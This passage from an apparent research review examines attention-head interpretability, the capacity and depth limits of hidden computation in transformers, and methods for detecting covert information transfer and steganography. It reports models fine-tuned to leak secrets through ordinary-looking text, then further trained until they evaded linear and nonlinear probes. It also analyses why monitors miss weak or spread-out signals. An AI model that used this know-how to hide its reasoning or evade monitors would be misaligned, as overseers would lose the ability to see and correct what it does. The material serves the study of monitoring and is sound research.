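A term is large only if the reading token contains the direction $u_k$ and the source token contains its partner $v_k$. In the name task, most of the 64 terms roughly cancelled, usually leaving 20 or fewer and often only two or three. Different inputs used different directions, so we cannot determine from the weights alone which ones matter.

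Their next study made the question causal. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the features that an earlier component writes onto a token and that make a later head attend to it. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, their presentation of the work, defines the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended there. The method works as follows:

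1. Take the attention score for the token of interest and subtract the average score of the other tokens. The result is positive whenever the token gets more than an equal share of attention.
2. Split this difference over the singular directions, and keep the smallest set of directions that accounts for all of it.
3. Work out how much each earlier component contributed to the residual stream along those directions, and again keep the smallest set that accounts for the total.
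4. Repeat the process for the heads found in this way.

This method needs only one run of the model, and it also exposed what Franco and Crovella call control signals, which cause attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a head's attention when the head has nothing useful to copy. These signals can occupy very few dimensions. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the keys of sink tokens often lie in only one or two.

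The 2025 method included many connections that turned out not to matter. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved it by considering every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction, and by measuring the effect on the actual attention weight after the softmax. They call the new version ACC++. For the name task, the average number of connections fell sharply:

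| Model | 2025 method | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction.

Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe each signal in words, and a model to judge whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. The fit was better to a statistically significant degree for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, as they acknowledge, and the judge's median accuracy in Gemma was only 60%. Many of these signals therefore have some consistent meaning, but the descriptions are often poor, and they were worst in Gemma, the largest of the three models.

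### Why singular directions might match features

All of this work assumes that a head's singular directions correspond to features. This is surprising because singular directions are always at right angles to one another, while features in superposition overlap.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the assumption holds. They added an attention head to the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the reading token and another in the source token. After training, the head had one large singular value, and its two singular directions matched those two features. These two features had also become orthogonal to all the others.

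The matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ has to turn the source feature $w_1$ into a vector that matches the query feature $w_0$ and no other. This pulls $\Omega w_1$ towards $w_0$ and $\Omega^\top w_0$ towards $w_1$. Applying $\Omega$ and then $\Omega^\top$ therefore returns $w_1$ to its own direction, which is the condition for a singular vector. Franco and colleagues proved that the features match singular vectors exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions and the head needs only one pair, and approximately if the features overlap only slightly.

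With several pairs, the features the head needs become orthogonal during training because this reduces interference. In a larger network with 100 features, all 20 pairs matched singular directions. When the head needed more pairs than it had dimensions, some pairs shared directions, but most singular directions still matched a feature.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If singular directions match features, a few directions should account for most of a head's attention. In Pythia-160M, the number needed in the name task fell during training and typically ended up between one and four. To check whether this was only because attention matrices have low rank, the researchers rotated the singular directions at random, which leaves the rank and the singular values unchanged. The effect disappeared. This is good evidence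 that the singular directions are special, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature, since some may only reflect directions common to many features.

### Splitting one head into many functions

Ahmad and colleagues asked how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They gave every direction in every head and MLP an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to keep the model's predictions the same while setting as many weights to zero as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced a deleted direction's activations with those from a slightly different prompt with a different answer, so later layers still had realistic input.

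| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, before and after | Same top answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 79% and 70% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 77% and 75% | 86% |
| Predicting a larger number | 95.2% | – | 33% |

If the remaining 9% of directions in the name task were spread evenly, each 64-wide matrix would keep five or six. Ahmad et al. conclude that removing so many directions has minimal impact. That is fair for the pronoun task, but on the number task the reduced model rarely gave the same answer as the original.

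Ahmad and colleagues also looked inside head 9.6, which seems to combine several functions even though it is classed as a "name mover". One direction separated names (+3.5 on average) from actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4). Another responded to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention. The strongest direction responded to the first token of any text, 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later ones. These interpretations rest on a few prompts, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes.

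### How little of a path a signal needs

ACC++ tested whether its signals mattered by removing some of them from the residual stream in the name task. The vectors before and after had nearly the same length and a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99, so the change was only about 14% as long as the vector, or 2% of its squared length. Yet it often had a measurable effect on the model's performance.

A summary that keeps only the strongest directions in a model's activations could easily leave out such a signal. Keeping only the strongest directions in the weights could miss it just as easily, because Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to attention in Pythia often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

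Most of the signals in these studies control where a head attends, and pointing to something needs less capacity than copying it. An inhibition head only has to indicate one of two names, while a name mover must be able to copy any name. Luger and colleagues note that copying and succession need many directions in the OV path. They suspect that the basic units of attention often have a rank above one, perhaps between two and six, and that some may need nearly the full width of a head. A small signal therefore doesn't mean the rest of the path is empty. In the inhibition head 8.6, the choice of which name to avoid passes mainly through one of 64 directions, which leaves the other 63 free to carry other information.

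## How hidden content can travel inside the network and through the text

A language model can carry information to a later token in two ways. Attention heads can copy it from the activations at an earlier token, or the model can write it into the text and read it back. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at each token can hold tens of thousands of times as much information as the token itself. But heads can pass a result on only a limited number of times before the model has to write it into the text.

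### How much room each route has

While Llama-3.1-8B generates text, it stores a key and a value for each token in 8 shared heads in each of 32 layers. With 128 coordinates of 16 bits each, this comes to

$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 16 = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ bits per token.}$$

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys at most 17 bits, about 62,000 times less. A token of ordinary prose conveys even less, because the model can predict much of the text. Each token adds about 3 bits, judging by the books in Kuratov and colleagues' experiment.

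But most of those million bits of storage can't hold anything new. In the first layer, a token's keys and values depend only on the token and its position, so their 32,768 bits of storage contain at most 17 bits about the text. Higher layers also draw on earlier tokens. But there are only $128{,}256^n$ possible texts of $n$ tokens, so everything the model has stored by the $n$th token can contain at most $17n$ bits about the text. Filling the storage of a single position would take about 62,000 arbitrary tokens.

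A later token can't take in a million bits at once either, since its own residual stream has only 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 bits.

In Kuratov and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B passed 4,866 bits from one position to later ones through keys and values, nearly 300 times what a single token can convey. A model would probably pass on the results of its own computation less efficiently.

These corrections do not matter for a small secret. Even the lowest estimate of a single head's capacity, about 19 bits, is enough to identify a token, so the width of a head does not stop a small secret from moving inside the network.

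### Illegible, but possible to recompute

The stored keys and values are determined entirely by the text and the model's weights. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested this on six models from four families. Each model generated 30 tokens twice, once with its stored keys and values and once without them, always choosing the most likely token. Both runs produced the same tokens in all six models.

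Anyone who has the weights and the complete text can recompute whatever moved between the tokens, apart from small rounding differences, so there's no need to save it at the time. For a 1,000-token conversation, the keys and values of Llama-3.1-8B take up 131 megabytes, while the text takes up about two kilobytes.

Suppose a user asks a model to pick a number between 1 and 100 and keep it secret. A standard language model can't privately pick one at random, as a person could, because its only randomness comes from sampling tokens, and those tokens appear in the text. So if the model has picked a number, the text so far determines which one. Running the model again on the same text would recreate the same activations and therefore the same number.

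The investigator would still need a probe or some other detector to find the number among a million bits per token that are in a format nobody designed for people. But the investigator can repeat the run as often as necessary and change one thing at a time.

Recomputing activations also requires the model's weights, which most users of commercial models don't have, and the whole input, including any instructions the user didn't see. It would become harder if a model kept activations as a memory between conversations, because recreating that memory would require every earlier conversation that contributed to it.

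### Why long computations have to return to the text

A head in one layer reads what the layers below have produced, and its output is available only to the layers above. Each transfer to another token therefore takes the information up by at least one layer, and nothing inside a standard transformer brings it back down. If $x_j^{(k)}$ is the residual stream at token $j$ after layer $k$, the longest possible chain of transfers in Llama-3.1-8B is

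$$x_{j_0}^{(0)} \to x_{j_1}^{(1)} \to x_{j_2}^{(2)} \to \dots \to x_{j_{32}}^{(32)}$$

After 32 transfers, the model can only use the result to choose the next token. That token then enters at the first layer, and the computation can continue for another 32 layers.

The limit applies to steps that depend on one another, not to the total amount of work, because a transformer processes many tokens in parallel. Schulz and colleagues mention tasks that fall under the limit and tasks that don't. A transformer can add up a long list of numbers modulo 3 without writing any subtotals, because it can combine the numbers in parallel. In a shell game, a ball starts under one of five cups, and the cups keep changing places. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a model of fixed size can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, and in a longer game it has to write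 down where the ball is.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, then look for the longest chain of operations between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. They call the length of this chain the opaque serial depth. Summing 4,096 numbers adds 12 operations to the chain, because each round of adding in pairs halves how many numbers are left.

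For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper limit of

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

operations for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Making the text a thousand times longer adds only about 200. A long prompt gives a model many more places to work in parallel but hardly lengthens the chain.

These figures are upper limits because a cleverer arrangement of the same computation might have a shorter chain. Trained models are also unlikely to use all 11,662 operations for one line of reasoning, since most of them are the additions inside matrix multiplications.

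Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different basic operations and give an approximate formula for any standard transformer with $L$ layers and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d_{model}\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B and a text of 128,000 tokens, this gives $32 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 2{,}624$.

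The more detailed version of their formula includes head width, but only as a logarithm. Halving the width of every head in Llama-3.1-8B and doubling the number of heads would remove one operation from each layer, or about 1% of the total. So narrow heads do very little to limit the length of a hidden computation. The number of layers matters far more, and Sheffield and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with the total in open models.

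Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. Schnabel and colleagues proved that, with these steps, even a model with tiny bandwidth can solve any decidable problem.

| | Inside the network | Through the text |
|---|---|---|
| Room per token in Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,000,000 bits of storage | at most 17 bits |
| Where the information can go next | only to higher layers | back to the first layer |
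| Dependent steps | limited by the number of layers | as many as the model has tokens for |
| What a reader can see | nothing | every token, but not always what it is for |

### Architectures that feed activations back

The depth limit holds only if the text is the only way back to the first layer, and some newer designs add another way. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, this would return 65,536 bits to the first layer at each step, compared with 17 for a token.

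A less drastic design is the looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times before it chooses a token. Sheffield and colleagues worked out how such changes affect the longest hidden path:

| Design | Longest hidden path, compared with one ordinary pass |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that reasons in text | the same |
| All layers looped $k$ times | $k$ times as long |
| Looped, with keys and values shared between depths | grows in proportion to the number of tokens |
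| Hidden state fed back for 1,000 steps | 1,000 times as long |
| 1,000 steps in newly invented tokens with no human meaning | 1,000 times as long |

The last row shows that bandwidth does not determine depth. An invented token can carry as few bits as a word, but a long chain of these tokens could still hold a long computation that nobody can read.

The path in the third row grows so fast because the lowest layers at a new token can read keys and values that earlier tokens produced in their last loop. Sharing keys and values between layers doesn't have this effect when upper layers reuse those from lower layers, as in Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

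*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows by construction that a looped transformer can internally perform a substantial part of a written chain of thought. The number of visible tokens would then be a poor measure of how many steps the model had performed. But this might be hard to learn, because ordinary next-token training gives no direct feedback on the hidden steps.

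Some evidence suggests that looping affects oversight in practice. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the Ouro family of looped models with different numbers of loops on eight tasks. With more loops, the written reasoning gave a monitor less information on some tasks but not on others. The length of the reasoning stayed fairly stable on most tasks and did not explain the changes.

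Press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and Sheffield and colleagues note that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think depth could still have increased two or three times over those models. It remains unclear why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

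The increase in hidden depth can also depend on what researchers can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises it repeatedly, passes activations as well as text from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper limit on its hidden depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if those activations are opaque, but only 1.1 times if researchers can interpret them.

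Feeding activations back into the model removes the written steps that would otherwise divide a long computation into short stretches. This alone doesn't stop an investigator from recomputing the activations, as long as nothing random enters along the way.

### Computing across meaningless tokens

A model can also use filler tokens, such as a row of dots, that contain no information about the problem. Each one adds a position with its own residual stream, where attention heads can gather parts of the question and MLPs can process them. Heads at later positions can then read the results.

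Filler tokens such as dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A dot that appears whatever the model computes carries no result back to the first layer, so the chain of steps from question to answer must still fit within one pass through the layers. The theorem of He, Fan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, sets the same kind of limit for a model whose written reasoning has been replaced with filler.

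*Thinking Without Words* (2026) lists a 2024 paper by Pfau and colleagues among several that suggested such tokens could extend what a transformer can compute. Also in 2024, Goyal and colleagues found that special pause tokens could improve reasoning.

More recent work has tested large models that people use. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added filler to multiple-choice questions and found accuracy gains of up to 12.4 percentage points. Smaller models gained the most, and almost any kind of filler token helped them. A 32-billion-parameter model gained much less, though steadily. Adding more than 64 padding tokens, which normally extend short texts to a fixed length, badly hurt most of the models.

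*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found smaller effects in much larger models. On a task that required recalling two numbers from memory and adding them, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots, and Kimi K2's rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This would be expected if the model computes at the filler positions, because those positions can't attend to a question that comes after them.

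The effect of filler tokens varies widely with the task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler improved Qwen3-235B's performance at counting variables, but none helped with arithmetic, where the model scored close to zero with or without it. The model already got about 90% of multiplication problems right without filler. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised that by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to almost zero. Meaningless tokens can evidently interfere with a model's computation as well as allow more of it. Even where filler helped, written reasoning worked better.

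Frontier models can do a good deal of reasoning without filler or written steps. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to one of its figures, cited in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without visible text when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes have the same effect.

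No study has tested whether the capacity of attention heads explains these results, for example by varying the width of the heads and measuring how much filler helps. More positions give the heads more keys and values to read, so filler might help most when a single position cannot hold enough of the question. But the extra MLP computation at each filler position could explain the gains just as well. The improvement in frontier models might likewise come from deeper networks, better use of the same layers, or more facts and shortcuts in the weights.

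### Why hidden reasoning asks more of attention than a hidden message

In a standard transformer, a hidden computation that needs more dependent steps than the layers allow must pass through written tokens. To make those tokens look like ordinary text about something else, the model has to reason steganographically. The depth measure would not reveal this, because Sheffield and colleagues count written text as a readable point even when training has made it hard to understand. They do this so that they can apply the measure before training begins.

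Steganographic messaging is much simpler, because the model starts with the complete message. At each step, attention heads fetch the next piece, and the model chooses words that fit both that piece and the visible topic. Only the receiver has to recover the hidden pieces from the text.

In steganographic reasoning, the model both writes the hidden content and reads it back. Before each new step, attention heads have to find the earlier tokens that contain the latest hidden value. The model must decode that value from words whose ordinary meaning is unrelated to it, combine it with the next piece of the problem, and then choose words that encode the result. Decoding uses some of the model's limited depth, because later layers can't begin the new step until earlier ones have recovered the old value.

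Mistakes also accumulate in a computation where each value depends on the one before. If a model makes an error in 5% of steps, its chance of getting through 24 steps without an error is $0.95^{24}$, or 29%. At the same error rate, a message of 24 separate values will contain about one wrong value, and the rest will be correct.

Schulz and colleagues found that models learn steganographic messaging far more easily than steganographic reasoning, except when the visible task makes it especially convenient to hide information. When models failed at the reasoning, they often got the first few hidden values right and the rest no better than by chance. Schulz and colleagues interpret this as the models working out those first values internally and then just writing them down, which amounts to messaging. The depth limit would explain why this works for only a few steps, but the researchers did not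 measure it at the level of layers or heads.

Nobody has tested whether the limits on attention heads make steganographic reasoning hard. The difficulty seems more likely to lie in finding the right tokens and reading them for something other than their usual meaning than in the number of bits a head can carry. The position of a ball under one of five cups takes only 2.3 bits, far below the lowest estimate for a single head. The exception also suggests that the number of bits is not the problem, since a model has the same heads whatever the visible task is. If the difficulty does lie in finding and reading the tokens, wider heads would not help much, and a model could overcome it through training without changing its architecture.

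## Detecting hidden transfer at the attention heads

Anyone with a model's weights and the full text can rerun the model and recover everything its attention heads moved. Most of that is ordinary context, so an investigator has to find the part that matters and then show that the model uses it. The structure of attention helps, because what a layer adds at position $i$ is a sum with one term for each head $h$ and source token $j$:

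$$\text{attn}_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

If we record the attention weights from one run, we can compute every term exactly. Each term is a vector, and at the last position of a 1,000-token text, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B produce about a million of them, one for each head and token.

A large term can be unimportant, because other terms may cancel it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) similarly splits a model's final prediction into terms, one for each MLP unit and each value coordinate of each head. Across 18 models, the terms that counted against the predicted token typically summed to seven times the net total. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net total, whereas counts that ignore the terms' signs run to thousands.

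### Following one planted bit

Tracing is easiest when the investigator chooses the secret. Take two prompts that are identical except for one word, which is "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and run the model on both. Then:

1. Subtract the two residual streams at the source token. The result, $\delta$, is everything that differs there because of the bit.
2. Multiply $\delta$ by each head's value matrix to see how much of it reaches the value vector.
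3. Compare each head's output at the destination between the two runs.
4. Patch one head's output from the "yes" run into the "no" run, and check whether the model's answer changes.

The third step needs some care, because a head's output can change for two reasons. Writing 1 for the "yes" run and 0 for the "no" run, the difference splits exactly:

$$\text{out}_i^1 - \text{out}_i^0 = W_O\Big[\sum_j A^0_{ij}\,(v_j^1 - v_j^0) \;+\; \sum_j (A^1_{ij} - A^0_{ij})\, v_j^1\Big]$$

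The first sum is the change in what the head copies, and the second is the change in where it attends. In an earlier example, a head had one value coordinate and two tokens with values 0 and 10. A "no" split the attention equally, and a "yes" gave 90% of it to the token with value 0. The values are the same in both runs, so the first sum is 0, and the second is $0.4 \times 0 - 0.4 \times 10 = -4$. An investigator who tracked only the values would have missed this change, so investigators also need to check the attention scores, for example by patching the keys and the values separately.

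(Both sums include tokens after the source, which may have picked up the bit in an earlier layer. To isolate the direct route, the investigator can hold those tokens fixed.)

*Reading Between the Dots* applied this kind of patch to computation across filler tokens. The experiment used 500 pairs of addition problems, with the problems in each pair differing only in a fact the model had to recall. It replaced the keys and values at one problem's filler positions with those from its partner. With 100 dots as filler, the partner's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

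They also tested whether the position of the filler tokens mattered in problems with two recalled numbers. Replacing the whole filler region moved the partner's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where they could decode the first number moved it up by 65 places, while replacing the other 41 positions moved it by only 12 places. This is strong causal evidence that those 12 positions carry the number.

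The paper leaves open which heads are responsible. In DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models tested, all heads in a layer build their keys and values from the same compressed vector. Replacing stored vectors therefore changes what every head in that layer reads, so an investigator would have to patch the heads' outputs one by one.

Researchers should first show that a tracing method works on a case where the route is known. Oskin created such a case by installing an attention head that marks a certain token, and an MLP unit two layers higher that reads the mark. The installed behaviour appeared only where that token had occurred earlier in the text.

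### What the null space can rule out

If $W_V \delta = 0$, the difference $\delta$ lies in the value matrix's null space, so the head cannot copy it, whatever the attention weights are. This is the only test here that can prove a head cannot copy a difference using just the model's weights and a single subtraction.

An exact zero will be rare in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head reads about 1/32 of the squared length of a random direction, or 18% of its length. A more useful question is how well anyone could tell "yes" from "no" by looking at the value vector. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the value vectors for reasons unrelated to the bit, the separation between the two answers is

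$$d' = \sqrt{(W_V \delta)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (W_V \delta)}$$

If that other variation is Gaussian, the best possible classifier is right with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0.1 gives 52%, little better than guessing, and 4.5 gives 99%. The faint signal described earlier, which shifted each of 128 coordinates up or down by a fifth of a standard deviation, has a $d'$ of about 4.5. An investigator could treat a head as ruled out if $d'$ stays close to zero for every pair of prompts. An average near zero is not enough, because the bit might push the value vector one way in some contexts and the opposite way in others.

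The same test works for keys. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 8 value matrices and 8 key matrices, with 2,048 rows in total, so at least 2,048 of the 4,096 directions at a source token have no effect on the keys or the values. A difference in those directions cannot reach any later token through that layer, apart from a small leak through layer normalisation. In GPT-2 small, the value matrices alone can cover all 768 directions, so a whole layer may have no directions to rule out.

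But passing the test in one layer is weak evidence about the next, because the MLP in between can rewrite the bit into a direction that heads can read, and heads in later layers read other directions anyway. A complete test would compare the source token's keys and values in every layer. If they were identical in both runs, no later token could have received the bit from that source. They will almost never be identical, though, because a model's ordinary processing leaves traces of every word.

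### Why a successful probe proves little

Nikolaou and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under certain conditions, different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all of these conditions. The complete set of hidden states therefore determines the text. If a probe can read a password in the prompt from later tokens, that may show only that the model has processed its prompt.

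A probe can also succeed by memorising its training labels. With 128 inputs and a constant, a linear probe can fit almost any yes-or-no labels for 129 texts, including random ones. If an investigator joins the residual streams of 32 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 131,072 inputs and could fit any labels for 1,000 texts. Only accuracy on new texts can show that the probe has done more than memorise.

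*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study with the same problem. It showed pictures of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

Several checks help to guard against these errors:

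| Check | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test the probe on new texts with new secrets | The probe memorised its examples |
| Train it on shuffled labels | The procedure reports success whatever the data |
| Train it on a network with random weights | The result does not depend on anything the model learned |
| Train it on the model from before the suspect training | The probe reads ordinary traces of the prompt |
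| Patch the direction it found | The model does not use the information |

To call a transfer covert, the investigator has to argue that the visible task gave the model no reason to make it, even if the result passes every check. For example, when a user asks a model to repeat a password, the model must carry the password forward, and that transfer would pass every check without being covert.

### How spreading and compensation hide an effect

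Models often spread one behaviour over several heads, and they could spread a hidden bit the same way. Suppose 64 heads each carry a weak copy with a $d'$ of 0.5. A probe on any one of them is right 60% of the time, which would be easy to overlook. But if the noise in the heads is independent, their separations combine to $\sqrt{64} \times 0.5 = 4$, and a probe on all 64 together is right 98% of the time. It therefore makes sense to probe a whole layer before narrowing the search.

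Ablation can also make important heads look unimportant, because other parts of the model can make up for what is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the name task in GPT-2 small, where the model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three main name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads took over. The damage from removing both groups together was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

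Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring every head's importance twice:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

Here $S$ is the set of main heads and $E(u)$ is how much the output changes when head $u$ is removed. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, the backup has the higher score 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. As a control, removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to the amount of damage. Its main limitation is that the investigator must already know some of the main heads.

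Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation of the same kind of effect. They studied how four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They adjusted the signal in the few neurons that mattered most and measured how the contribution of later components changed:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\, \lambda$$

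At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. A straight line with a slope reliably different from zero fitted 68 of the 81 components tested, and the slope was negative for 52 of them. These 52 act as counterweights, which push against the signal even when nobody has interfered with the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

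On this account, no backup switches on after an ablation. Suppose a head adds 3 to an answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so their combined contribution falls from 1 to 0, and the head appears to be worth 1 instead of 3. The two papers disagree about whether the other components were active beforehand, but in either case a single ablation can greatly understate what a head does. Holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation avoids much of this problem, because they cannot respond to the change.

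### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that tests every head at every token will raise a great many false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers. If each test wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases, then on average

$$1{,}024 \times 0.01 \approx 10$$

heads raise an alert at every position, or about 10,000 in a 1,000-token text. This average holds even if the tests are correlated. (Groups of four heads share a value vector, so testing value vectors instead of heads would reduce the alerts to between two and three per position.)

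A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more real signals. The table below assumes a signal that raises one head's score by 4.5 standard deviations, as in the faint example above:

| False alarms allowed | Rate per test | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 per position | 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 98.5% |
| 1% chance per position | about 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 59% |
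| 1% chance per 1,000-token text | about 1 in 100 million | 5.6 | 13% |

A probe that is right 99% of the time on one head can be nearly useless for monitoring all of them, because its errors add up across heads. If only one conversation in 10,000 contains a hidden message, a monitor that flags 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms for each real case, even if it never misses one.

Detection works much better if the investigator already suspects a particular source and destination, because there are far fewer tests to run. It also improves if a message spans many tokens and the monitor adds up the evidence across them. Investigators can also test whether a model as a whole leaks secrets, which requires one decision per model instead of a thousand per token.

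### Probes on models trained to leak

Two studies have taken this last approach. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, ICML 2026) tested models fine-tuned to leak a secret from the prompt through ordinary-looking text. Linear probes on the later layers read the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in these models than in the base models. At the final layer, the probes usually read 95–100% of the secret's bits correctly in the fine-tuned models and about 60% in the base models.

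Guessing would give 50%, so the base models scored above chance even though they were not leaking anything. Only the difference between the two models is evidence of a leak. That difference was largest at the final layer, where a model's next token is determined. If a model's choice of words depends on a secret, a probe at that layer can probably read the secret, however it got there. The result is good evidence that the training left a detectable trace, but it does not show which heads carried the secret from the prompt.

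In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) extended the test to five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and added a probe that could learn nonlinear patterns. They set the threshold so that repeated tests of the unmodified model would exceed it 5% of the time, and flagged a model only if it exceeded the threshold in every layer they tracked. The linear probe missed one of the five leaking models and the nonlinear probe missed a different one, so the two probes together flagged all five.

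The researchers then trained the models further to defeat the linear probe. All five models evaded both the linear and nonlinear probes, even though they had trained against only the linear one. The probes could detect the secret in all five again when the test prompts followed a fixed template, such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", which reduced the variation in wording.

A clean result from a probe is weak evidence if the model's developer could have trained against such probes. The fixed template worked against models trained on varied prompts, but a model also trained against that template might again escape detection. The 5% false-alarm rate is for the unmodified model. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, so the rate could be different for models fine-tuned without hidden content.

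### Measuring what only the model can use

For content hidden in text, another approach is to ignore the activations and measure who benefits from the text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare a receiver, which may know a hidden code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt the same task with and without the text $Z$. If $U$ is a model's score on the task, the benefit to each is

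$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(\text{with } Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(\text{without } Z), \qquad I_{\text{sen}} = U_{\text{sen}}(\text{with } Z) - U_{\text{sen}}(\text{without } Z)$$

The steganographic gap is the difference, which they usually divide by the receiver's benefit:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The normalised gap is 0.75, the fraction of the receiver's 40-point improvement that the sentinel does not gain.

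Anwar and colleagues tested this on cases where they knew the answer. They trained models to track a series of coin flips using private codewords. The normalised gap was about 0 when the receiver and sentinel were the same model, 0.29 when the sentinel had some of the codewords, and 0.92 when it had none. In another test, a model's summaries of loan applications contained hints of the applicant's nationality that any capable reader could pick up. The gap was not positive, which is the correct result for a public code.

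The measure depends heavily on the choice of sentinel and task. A weaker sentinel sometimes gained more from a text than the receiver did because it needed more help, which made the gap negative. One cipher left numbers unchanged, so the gap was close to zero when the task was to solve a maths problem. The gap was large when the task was to notice remarks in the same text about being tested. An auditor who chooses the wrong task could miss the hidden content.

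The gap can suggest that a text conveys more to the model than to other readers, which would give an investigator reason to trace the attention heads that read the text back. The gap cannot reveal internal transfer, because such transfer leaves nothing in the text for the sentinel to read.

### No trace to particular heads so far

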